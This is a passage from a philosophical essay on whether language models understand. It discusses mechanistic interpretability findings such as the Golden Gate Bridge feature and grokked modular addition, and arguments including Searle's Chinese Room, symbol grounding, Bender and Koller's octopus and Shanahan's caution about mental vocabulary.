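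It is weaker evidence about what the compression consists of. Block suggests that a modest number of stored conversations, combined with keyword tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as a person who is bored and only half listening. A language model could likewise converse fairly well by combining memorised passages with shortcuts.

Block also describes a computer that simulates every particle in a philosopher's body and types whatever the philosopher would type. It stores no conversations, and it could run for a decade on the same apparatus. Block thinks that it would be computing trajectories and not doing philosophy, but his verdict is more tentative than the one about the table, and less convincing. The simulation would contain counterparts of the philosopher's neurons, arranged as hers are, so anyone who thinks that inner organisation decides has a good reason to count it as thinking.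 Whether it counts depends largely on whether one describes the machine at the level of particles or at the level of the brain they make up.

### Three kinds of inner structure

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) are more specific about the kind of processing that could amount to understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three kinds by what the system connects.

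| Kind of understanding | What the system connects | Structure it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | A feature | Descriptions and pictures of one bridge |
| State-of-the-world | Things that happen to be related in fact | Links between features | Michael Jordan and basketball |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit that carries out a general procedure | Sums on a clock face |

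Each kind builds on the one above it in the table, since a network needs features before it can link them. In a simplified example from Beckmann and Queloz, one neuron stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and a later one for being in San Francisco. A large weight between them stores the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, because activity in the first neuron then drives activity in the second. In real networks both features are directions spread over many neurons, but the weights can link them in the same way. These links stay fixed after training, but a system can also represent a changing situation. The main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained on records of the board game Othello.

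A fixed link between Michael Jordan and basketball connects features rather than strings of words, so it works however somebody phrases the question, while LOOK-UP's list needs an entry for each phrasing. But a system with many such links may still be unable to say why any of the facts hold or what else would change if one of them changed. The case for understanding is much stronger when the system has a procedure that generates the facts.

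### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In the standard example of conceptual understanding, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic searched for features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. To separate the features, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-describes a layer's activations using a few items from a very long list. Its training penalises it for using many items at once and for failing to rebuild the original activations accurately. The researchers then looked at which inputs activated each item most strongly.

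One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and to pictures of it. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also respond to all of these, so the researchers checked how specific this one was. It activated most strongly only when the input was about the Golden Gate Bridge.

They also used *steering* to test whether the feature affected what the model wrote. They held the feature at ten times its normal maximum while a user asked Claude about its physical form. Claude had previously answered that, as an AI, it had none. Now it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and cables. It also kept bringing unrelated conversations back to the bridge.

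Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is a causal lever that the system uses to produce its output. The experiment clearly shows that the feature can change the output. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on the feature in ordinary use, because a feature at ten times its maximum puts the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. A more direct test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the model still correctly says where the bridge is.

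### When a feature represents something

Even a very specific feature might accompany the bridge without representing it, as a rash accompanies measles. Philosophers have therefore proposed further conditions, two of which Beckmann and Queloz draw from Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026). The feature must help cause the model's successful behaviour concerning the bridge, and the model must use the feature in a way that explains that success.

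A feature could affect a model's output without meeting the requirement about explanation, because its connection to the bridge might play no part in explaining that effect. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a similar example of a soprano who sings a word that means love and shatters a glass. The sound breaks the glass, but its meaning is irrelevant, since the same sound would have broken the glass even if it had meant something else.

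Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, uses Dretske's theory to explain how a state's meaning can affect behaviour. Suppose a state in an animal's brain tends to occur when fruit is overhead. If the animal reaches up when in that state, it often gets fruit, so learning strengthens the link between the state and the reaching. The link exists *because* the state indicated fruit, and for Dretske this makes the state a representation of fruit. In a thermostat, an engineer sets up the corresponding link, so the meaning comes from the engineer. A neural network is more like the animal in this respect, since training strengthens its links according to how well they work.

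A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Mollo and Millière (2025), as reported by Beckmann and Queloz, hold that language models meet this condition because training selects inner states for their effects, which gives those states functions. A state whose function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge is wrong if it becomes active for something else.

A feature's function can be hard to determine, though. Suppose a photograph of the red suspension bridge in Lisbon strongly activated the feature. This would be an error if the feature's function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, but not if its function is to represent red suspension bridges. Without independent evidence about the function, a researcher could turn any mistake into a success by redescribing what the feature is for. Training provides some evidence. Texts about the two bridges go on to mention different cities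 and histories, so a network that tells the bridges apart will make better predictions. That favours the narrower function, provided the training material mentioned both bridges often enough for the difference to matter.

A successful probe by itself, like the one for true and false statements in Llama-3-8B, meets few of these conditions.

### Addition on a clock face

The clearest example of principled understanding comes from an accidental discovery. A researcher went on holiday and left a small network training on sums. The network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but when the researcher returned, it was answering new sums correctly. This sudden, late improvement on unseen cases is called *grokking*.

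Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed the inner workings of a network that had learned addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 rather than 126. They trained the network on some of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums without giving it any rule. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

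The network's method is easiest to follow on a clock face, where the modulus is 12 and each hour is 30°. To add 8 and 7, the method converts them to 240° and 210°. These add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. A full turn leads back to the same point on the circle, so the method needs no separate step to subtract 12.

The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which give a point's horizontal and vertical position on a circle. It combines two numbers with the standard formulas for adding angles:

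cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 240° and 210°, the cosine of their sum is (−0.5 × −0.866) − (−0.866 × −0.5), which is 0. The sine is (−0.866 × −0.866) + (−0.5 × −0.5), which is 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the total. On the clock, the correct answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.866, which is rather close. With 113 numbers, neighbours are only about 3° apart, and the wrong answers on either side of the correct one score 0.998.

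To separate them, the network does the same calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds. Suppose we add a second circle on which each hour counts for 150° instead of 30°. The correct answer scores 1 on both circles, for a total of 2. The neighbours 2 and 4 each score 0.866 on the first circle and −0.866 on the second, which add up to 0. The next-highest totals now belong to 1 and 5, with 1 each. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five speeds.

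As part of their evidence that the network worked this way, the researchers switched off parts of it at various points in training. They disabled the proposed circuit to see how well the network did from memory, then disabled everything else to see how well the circuit did alone. They found three stages. The network memorised the training sums, then the general circuit formed alongside the memorised answers, and finally the memorised answers faded. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in the last stage, so for a while the network contained a general method that its test results didn't show. The researchers saw grokking only when training included a penalty on large weights, which favours a compact circuit over a long list of memorised answers.

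Beckmann and Queloz think that the circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it brings many facts under one principle that is true of them. That seems too generous unless the target of understanding is very narrow. The network can't explain its answers, as Hills would require, and it can't take a different modulus as an input, so it can't compute what would follow if the numbers ran to 113 instead of 112. The circuit does justify confidence about all 12,769 sums, including those nobody has tested.

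A small network trained on one task may be a poor guide to a general language model, but *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* reports a related finding by Feucht and colleagues (2026) in Llama-3.1-8B. To work out what month comes eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and in later layers converts 14 into 2, for February. The researchers had expected it to use a circular representation of the months with 12 positions, which language models are known to have. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the addition whether the question is about months, weekdays, times of day or plain numbers.

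These neurons also use circles, but with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. The number 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19 on the circle of 5, but all four have different positions on the circle of 20. To find the month 7 months after August, the model would therefore first get 15 and then 3, for March, whereas the clock would give 3 directly.

Questions and answers alone could show that Llama handles months and weekdays well. Because Llama has a shared circuit for both, success on one also supports a prediction about the other, as long as the model uses that circuit for the question at hand.

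### How much to ask of a mechanism

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft claimed that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence, largely because it did well on tasks inspired by psychological tests. Grzankowski objects that such tests, like the bar exam, rely on background knowledge about the test-taker, which we lack for language models. When children or crows succeed, clever mimicry is an unlikely explanation because their brains are similar to those of adult humans. He proposes that researchers instead specify what process would amount to competence in some domain, and then look for it inside the model.

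In Grzankowski's first example, a test sentence says that John and Mary go to the shops and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, whom the model must name. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, correctly answers "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) traced the answer to a circuit that finds the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process because it involves nothing about giving or who gives to whom. A system that used the facts that John is the giver and that people don't usually give things to themselves would have a better claim to linguistic competence. The two processes can also differ in behaviour, since the rule about repeated names gives no answer if an extra clause mentions Mary a second time.

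A difference in inner organisation can matter even if it never affects behaviour. Grzankowski imagines two programs that both reject every Hispanic American applicant for a mortgage. One responds to an odd, financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide perfectly with being Hispanic American. The other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it. Both programs should be shut down, but he thinks only the second implements racism, and nobody could tell from their decisions which program is which.

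Freeborn's criterion is weaker. A system has "systematic understanding" if its inner model passes Dennett's test for a real pattern and predicts much better than chance. This understanding comes in degrees. A system that has only memorised its data has none, while one whose compact model supports good predictions across many conditions has a lot. By this standard, LOOK-UP understands nothing about falling objects and EQUATION understands something.

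The rule about repeated names probably meets Freeborn's standard for a narrow target, such as which name comes next in sentences of this type. Grzankowski could accept that, since he leaves open whether GPT-2 Small is intelligent about repeated words and denies only that it shows competence with the verb "to give". Much of their apparent disagreement disappears once each specifies the target.

Freeborn and Grzankowski differ more over EQUATION. Freeborn wants stable principles that connect the inner model to the target, and a programmer can provide those by stipulating that *t* stands for seconds. On the theory of meaning that Grzankowski favours, the symbol would then get its meaning from the programmer, as the thermostat's metal strip does, and the program would only be manipulating symbols. A network that had learned the same formula from observations would have a better claim to understanding.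 People who care mainly about how far they can rely on predictions have little reason to insist on this difference.

Nobody can tell from a network's size or design whether it has memorised its training data or compressed it. In an experiment that Freeborn describes, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that networks could learn random labels, which they could do only by memorising them. Yet the same kinds of network generalised well when the labels were real, so a network's ability to memorise all its data does not show that it has done so.

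### Whether the view favours tidy mechanisms

The circuit for modular addition is an attractive example partly because people can follow the trigonometry. A critic might suspect that researchers say a network understands when it works like something they would have designed, and dismiss it as a collection of tricks when it doesn't.

The suspicion has some basis. Beckmann and Queloz count it in Othello-GPT's favour that a simple probe can read the state of the board from its activations, because this shows a structure that is intelligible to us. But simple probes failed when researchers labelled the discs as black or white, and worked only when the labels showed which discs belonged to the player about to move. The network itself had not changed, so if being intelligible to researchers were the criterion, Othello-GPT would have begun to understand the game when researchers changed their labels.

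A better reason to care about simple probes is that they do the same arithmetic as the first step of a layer. Any information they can read is therefore in a form that later layers can use directly, whether or not people find that form elegant.

Beckmann and Queloz also tie trust to parsimony. They say that people with mature understanding try to explain a great deal with a few principles, whereas a language model mixes good circuits with shortcuts. They take a more relaxed view in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, where they argue that having many parallel mechanisms need not be a defect and can make a model more robust. They now ask for "sound circuitry", which means that the network's inner states must match the parts and dependencies of the domain that matter for the task, and its operations must exploit that match reliably across a specified range of cases.

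This is a clear improvement, because neatness is neither necessary nor sufficient for soundness. The rule about repeated names in GPT-2 Small is neat, but it has little to do with giving. Few people would design a calendar that uses circles of 5 and 20 positions to find February, but the method tracks how months follow one another and gives the right answer. The improvement also fits what Block said about his Martians.

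The critic is still right that researchers find the procedures they think to look for, and that a circuit they can explain in a paragraph is more likely to end up in a paper. People also have to interpret a mechanism's states to decide whether it is sound. A sprawling mechanism might track the causes of a disease very well without anybody recognising what it does. Finding a sound circuit can therefore support a claim that a system understands something, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

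## The view that understanding needs meaning or experience

Some philosophers hold that a system could give all the right answers by sound procedures and still not understand. For example, a network may have a circuit that tracks the order of the months and correctly works out which one comes eight months after June, but one may still doubt that the network knows what a month is. These philosophers disagree about what would be missing. It might be meaning, if the symbols stand for nothing to the system itself, or grounding, the connection between the symbols and the things they are about, or conscious experience. A machine could meet one of these requirements without meeting the others, and different evidence bears on each, though people often treat them as a single objection.

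### The Chinese Room

The Chinese Room began as a response to programs that answered questions about stories. Roger Schank's group at Yale had given its programs information about what usually happens in restaurants. If a story described a man who got a burned hamburger and stormed out without paying, a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story didn't say so.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing the job of a program that answers questions about stories. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing back other symbols. They call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he returns answers, but he doesn't know this. In time, his answers look as good from outside as a native speaker's, and as good as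 those he gives to questions about English stories. Yet he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

Searle's target is what he calls strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He has no objection to using computers as a tool for studying the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his reasoning roughly like this:

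1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument, which relies on the room to support its third premise:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic. They operate on symbols according to their shapes.
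2. Minds have contents, or semantics. Their states are about things.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

Searle's argument goes much further than Block's argument about the machine that stores every conversation, because it rules out every program, including one that reproduces each neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines the man in the room opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes laid out like the speaker's neurons, and thinks that neither the man nor the pipes would understand. Searle says that brains are machines, and that something made of different material could also understand if it had the relevant causal powers of a brain. He therefore doesn't limit understanding to living things, and denies only that running a program could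 be enough to provide those powers.

### The Chess Room

Searle returned to the argument in 1999, two years after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, he described how the machine chose its moves. It examined 200 million positions per second, followed the possibilities about twelve levels deep, and gave each final position a score based on about 8,000 factors. It then made the move that led to the best score.

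Searle imagines a man who has never learned chess sitting in a room, where he receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a board. He looks up what to do in a rule book and passes back other symbols. If the book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside conclude that he is a strong player. Searle says they are wrong, because the man understands nothing about chess, and no computer understands it merely by running the same program. The symbols the computer processes could just as well represent baseball plays or dance steps. Turing had described a similar arrangement in 1948, in which a person who doesn't know chess carries out a chess program on paper.

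Searle seems right about the man, but not knowing that the symbols stand for chess matters less than not knowing what a Chinese word stands for. The Chinese word for a hamburger refers to something that exists apart from the language, whereas a bishop is just whatever moves as bishops move, and players who have lost one can use a bottle top. Someone who had mastered a dance with exactly the structure of chess, and knew which steps threatened which and why, would have little left to learn about chess. The man in the room lacks that mastery, since he follows the book without seeing why any move is good. Whether Deep Blue's search and scoring amount to some of that mastery depends on how the program is organised, and can't be settled by pointing to the man's ignorance.

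### The systems reply

The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system of man, rules, stored symbols and notes understands Chinese, and the man is only a part of it, like a computer's processor. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this attributes understanding to a distributed system. Kurzweil made the same point in a letter to The New York Review of Books, writing that he understands English although none of his neurons do.

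Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers. If someone says that a subsystem in his head understands, Searle replies that the only reason to believe this is that the right symbols come out, and whether that is enough is the point in dispute. He adds that digestion can also be described as information processing, so by the same reasoning a stomach might understand something.

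The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to this. Jack Copeland points out that parts of a person can do things that the person can't, as when systems in the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball. David Cole notes that if somebody asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the reply wouldn't give Searle's height or breakfast. If the program also answered in Korean, with different memories and opinions, there would seem to be two speakers, and they couldn't both be Searle. On this "virtual mind" reply, a running program might create a mind distinct from both the man and the room, much as one games console can run two characters with different abilities.

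These replies block the inference that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't. Someone who believes in strong AI can say that running the program creates understanding somewhere without contradicting the premise about what Searle would understand. But the replies give no positive reason to think that the system understands, and Searle is right that nobody can cite the correct answers as proof of understanding when the dispute is about whether they prove it.

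Searle's more general argument depends on how one describes a running program. David Chalmers parodies it with recipes. A recipe is syntactic, and syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, yet following a recipe can produce a crumbly cake. Similarly, a program does nothing until it is run, but a computer running it is a physical system with causes and effects. Searle answers that a simulation still isn't the real thing, since a computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza. But a simulated calculation does give a real sum, and if understanding is a grasp of how things depend on one another, it may be closer to calculation than to digestion. Searle would reject even the calculation example, since he holds that a calculator's symbols stand for numbers only because people use them that way.

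### Reworkings of the room

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) focuses on the man's rule book rather than the man. A competent Chinese speaker can answer questions such as "What is 7,823 + 4,567?", and there are infinitely many such questions. A table for every pair of numbers up to 9,999 would have 100 million entries and still not cover 10,000 + 1. The method children learn at school needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length.

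Block's machine was logically possible because an hour's conversation has room for only finitely many questions. But a rule book that could handle arbitrary numbers would have to contain something like the school method, so the room would resemble EQUATION more than LOOK-UP, and the man would be doing more than fetching stored replies. This doesn't refute Searle's own argument, because he allowed the book to contain any formal procedure, and the man could carry digits without knowing that they were digits.

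In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, a 2026 preprint, Kim argues that the Chinese room persuades people because they picture somebody turning the pages of a fixed book. This picture contains two assumptions. The first is that a designer wrote the rules in advance, for symbols related only in the ways the rules state, so "mountain" is no closer to "river" than to any other symbol. The second is that the system has no access to what it is doing, so the man can't tell whether a question is about emotions or geography. Kim thinks these assumptions fitted the AI of 1980 but don't fit trained neural networks.

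Part of Kim's evidence is that as networks improve, those trained on pictures and those trained on text represent things in increasingly similar arrangements. Kim argues that this happens because both reflect the structure of the world, the one thing their training has in common. But people chose the pictures and wrote the text, so the similarity may partly reflect what people chose to show and describe. Gröger and colleagues (2026) also found that much of the overall similarity disappears after correcting for the size of the networks, although concepts that are neighbours in one network still tend to be neighbours in another.

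Searle had already considered neural networks in his 1999 review. An ordinary computer can carry out any computation that a neural network can, so the man could in principle do all the multiplications by hand, and he still wouldn't learn Chinese. Kim accepts that the formal argument may still hold and claims only that the intuition behind it has lost much of its support. This seems fair, because few people have any reliable sense of what to expect from a system in which a man multiplies numbers for millions of years. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point by imagining somebody who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them.

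By Searle's standard, no current robot, software agent or multimodal model (one that handles images or sound as well as text) understands anything. Cameras, motors and access to software only give a program more symbols to work on and give its output new effects. Searle admits that people would find it irresistible to attribute mental states to a robot that behaved like a person, but he thinks they should stop as soon as they learned that a program was producing the behaviour. Inspecting the program wouldn't provide evidence of understanding either, since researchers would find only more formal structure. Only evidence that the machine had the brain's relevant causal powers would count, and Searle doesn't say what those powers are or how anyone could detect them.

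### The robot reply and the dictionary

Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what "hamburger" means. People know because they have seen, made or eaten hamburgers, so the defenders propose putting the computer inside a robot with cameras, arms and wheels. Searle answered that the man could run the robot too. He would receive some symbols from a camera and send out others that moved the robot's legs, without knowing that he was doing either. Searle added that anyone who asks for cameras and legs has already given up the claim that a program is enough for understanding.

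Jerry Fodor thought this answer was too quick. He argued that Searle had shown only that a man in a robot's head is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and a thing, not that every link would be wrong. Fodor thought the right kind of causal connection was needed, though he couldn't say what that was.

In 1990 Stevan Harnad named the difficulty the symbol grounding problem. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts his comparison to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols to the senses, through an ability to pick out the things they name, and building other symbols from those. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will recognise a zebra on seeing one for the first time.

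Harnad's requirement that symbols be grounded is easier to test than Searle's requirement, because one can show a system some zebras and check whether it recognizes them. Harnad doesn't think grounding is all of understanding, since a robot with well-grounded symbols could still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange typed messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. The octopus is extremely good at finding statistical patterns but has never seen the islands or anything else the messages describe. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and begins to answer A in B's place.

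At first A notices nothing, since small talk follows familiar patterns. A then sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has no idea how to build one, but it may get away with saying it is a good idea. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus can't say anything useful, and A either discovers the deception or is eaten.

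Bender and Koller think that the octopus meant nothing by its earlier messages either, and that A gave them meaning by assuming that a person was trying to communicate. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker uses them to convey, which is usually about something outside language. Under this definition, a system trained only on the form of language would have no way to learn meaning.

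The story includes a prediction as well as a claim about meaning, and the prediction is a poor guide to current systems. Language models give sensible advice about bears because they were trained on a huge amount of text by people who know about bears, while the octopus had only the messages of two islanders. The models' success doesn't refute the claim about meaning, since good advice might still mean something only to its reader. But it makes the claim harder to test, because the models don't show the failure that was supposed to reveal the octopus's lack of understanding.

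In a formal version by Merrill and colleagues, a learner sees only text containing assertions, such as lines in a computer program stating that two expressions have the same value. If each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent and so behave as though it knew what they stood for. If values can change with context, as the reference of "she" does, there are some languages for which no procedure can do this. Human languages contain many context-dependent expressions. But the result is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a model must do badly on the text people actually write.

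### How a model's words could be about something

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning doesn't have to come from a link to things in the world. On the view they favour, called conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. This would explain how people understand words such as "unicorn" and "justice" without having anything to point to. It also implies that to tell whether a model has meanings, one has to examine how its inner states relate to one another, because knowing that it was trained on text isn't enough.

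*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that human concepts have their roles partly because of people's senses, bodies and shared practices, so a system that reproduces the roles need not have the meanings. The paper concludes that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. They work with what people have already said about the world, and people then interpret the output as being about the world.

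A further difficulty is that one pattern of relations can fit more than one subject, as Searle's remark about baseball plays and dance steps suggests. Anders Søgaard is more optimistic, arguing that reference is probably learnable from text because complex patterns of co-occurrence are stable across languages and between words and images. A very rich web of relations might fit only one arrangement of things, much as each new sensor on Dennett's thermostat ruled out some interpretations of its state. Even then, a critic could say that an observer being able to work out what the words refer to doesn't mean that the model refers to those things.

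Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the connection comes from the history of the words. In an example from Saul Kripke, a person believes only one thing about the mathematician Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Dedekind actually discovered. The false belief is still about Peano, because the person got the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano himself. A language model's training text belongs to the same chain. An ant's trail that happened to spell "Peano" would refer to nobody, because it would not be part of that chain.

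This is a strong reply to the claim that a model's words can't refer, although some philosophers would add that a speaker has to intend to use a name as others do. It gives much less support to the claim that a model understands. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because other English speakers could tell them apart, but he understood little about elms. Kim says that Borg (2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that a model's sentences have real content because they belong to an existing human practice, but that this doesn't give the model thoughts that are about things in their own right.

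Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière base meaning instead on the functions that a model's inner states acquire in training. When human raters reward true answers, training can favour an inner state because it carries correct information about something, such as Paris. The state would then be about Paris even if the model had no camera or body. But if raters prefer answers that merely sound convincing, the states that produce those answers may have the function of pleasing raters, and their link to Paris will be weaker.

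### What current systems are connected to

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists five kinds of grounding that Mollo and Millière distinguish. Current systems have only some of them.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Current systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relational | Words and other words | Text-only models have it |
| Referential | A word or inner state and the thing it is about | Disputed for text-only models, easier to defend for systems that perceive or act |
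| Sensorimotor | Words and perception or movement | Multimodal models have the perceptual part, and some robots have both |
| Communicative | Speakers and what they jointly take for granted | Models keep track of a conversation, but whether they share anything with the user is disputed |
| Epistemic | Statements and a body of recorded facts | Systems that consult databases or the web have it in part |

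A multimodal model can link the word "zebra" to the look of zebras. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) traced how such links arise inside small models trained on artificial data, and observed similar trends with a collection of conversations about images. These experiments concern links between words and a model's other inputs, so they don't show that those inputs are connected to anything in the world. In a deployed system the camera provides that connection, but the system can use a word to call up only what it is able to perceive. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* argues that a system loses whatever it can't look up in its own perception.

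A robot that fetches a cup on request also moves, and its sensors can detect the effects of its mistakes. Software agents can get similar feedback without a body. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do. Bender and Koller had imagined a model trained on a great deal of Java code without ever seeing what a program does when it runs, and they thought it absurd to expect that model to execute one. A coding agent, by contrast, runs programs and reads the results. When its plan mentions a file and its next command deletes that file, the word is connected to the thing about as directly as it is for a human programmer, though the same agent may have no such connection between the word "hamburger" and actual hamburgers.

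Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about a system's grounding by testing whether it picks out zebras, changing its camera input to see whether its words change, or consulting the records of its training. The records are sometimes the only relevant evidence, as with the AI therapist and the two people called Alex. But no test can show which kind of grounding understanding requires, because someone who thinks reference is enough and someone who insists on perception can accept all the same results and still disagree about whether a text-only model understands.

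### Whether grasping requires experience

By 2010 Searle was presenting the Chinese Room as proof that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1980 argument doesn't directly support this. Running a program might create understanding without any conscious experience, and a robot might have as much conscious experience as a dog without understanding any language.

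Chen and colleagues report that earlier epistemologists tended to dismiss a connection between understanding and conscious experience, while some recent ones think that understanding involves imagining, which they take to be a conscious experience. On this view, part of understanding an engine is picturing how it would run with a different valve. The common metaphors of "seeing" and "grasping" also suggest a conscious moment when someone realizes how several facts fit together. For example, a student can check every line of a proof and only later see why the theorem holds, and the student's understanding can seem to be that later experience.

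Other philosophers would say that the experience is just a sign of a new ability, such as being able to prove a similar theorem. De Regt's observation that the feeling of understanding can be mistaken supports them, as does the fact that people understand things they aren't thinking about. A sleeping mechanic, for example, still understands engines. That she would have the right experiences if she woke up and thought about engines is no reason to credit her understanding to those experiences rather than to her ability, because she would also be able to repair an engine.

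The encyclopedia also describes a stranger case, in which experience and behaviour are completely separate. Somebody hears the question "What's the sum of 5 and 7?" and has the conscious experience of hearing and understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?", but answers "12". If experience determines what a person understands, she misunderstood the question, even though she answered correctly and no listener could discover the mistake. The same problem arises with philosophers' zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as people do but experience nothing. If understanding required experience, a zombie engineer would understand nothing about bridges, even if she built good ones. Natural selection also couldn't have favoured people who understood over zombies, because both would have survived equally well.

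These cases suggest that the requirement has little to do with why people usually want to know whether someone understands bridges or arithmetic. They don't refute the requirement, since something can be real without being detectable. It is more plausible when the thing to be understood is itself an experience, such as pain or the look of red.

The fact that multimodal models process images, robots move about and agents change files doesn't show that they experience anything. Their self-reports are weak evidence, because they learned to talk about experience from people who have it. When questioned in 2024, ChatGPT replied that it understood English words and soon afterwards that it didn't truly understand meaning. Kim cites better evidence from a model whose reports about the concepts active inside it depended causally on those activations. Kim counts this as self-modelling, one of three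 dimensions of understanding. The other two are capturing the structure of the world and having subjective experience. The man in the Chinese Room has plenty of experience, but where Chinese is concerned he has hardly any of the other two dimensions. A language model might have plenty of those two and hardly any experience.

Whether any observation could reveal experience in a machine depends on which theory of consciousness is true. If experience consists in a certain organisation of information processing, researchers could look for that organisation inside a network. If it depends on specific causal powers of the brain, as Searle believes, they would have to study the hardware, and ordinary computer chips would probably lack those powers. Tests on machines can't easily decide between these theories, because researchers would already need to know which machines have experiences. Searle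 conceded that he couldn't prove that a computer, or the chair he was sitting on, isn't conscious, but he ruled out consciousness in both based on what is known about brains.

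## The view that machines should not be described in these terms

The writers discussed so far disagree about whether machines understand, but they all accept it as a proper question. Others would rather not apply "understand," or related words such as "know" and "believe," to machines. The most careful of them is Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London whose approach comes from the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

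### Shanahan on "knows" and "believes"

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) does not object to someone saying that her phone thinks it is in the car park, because people who say this do not mean it literally. But language models converse so well that people may start to mean such remarks literally.

In his main example, Alice asks Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built around a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might say that both of them knew, but only Bob knows that she is asking, has some idea of what she already knows, and answers in order to tell her something. Only he could check a map or argue the point if she doubted him.

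The model inside BOT only estimates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan thinks it is a mistake to equate knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing where Burundi is. The model completes "Twinkle, twinkle" in the same way, even though there is no fact about the world to know in that case.

This is a good reason not to infer knowledge from a correct completion. Shanahan also claimed that a model's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, which is harder to defend. The probe that separated true from false statements in Llama-3-8B suggests that they can be, at least for some kinds of sentence. Keller and Eisenmann think that arguments from the simplicity of the training objective rest on a misunderstanding of optimisation. Training rewards predicting the next word, and a network might do that in many ways.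 Shanahan could reply that real sensitivity to truth includes being able to check, and that a model by itself can't check anything.

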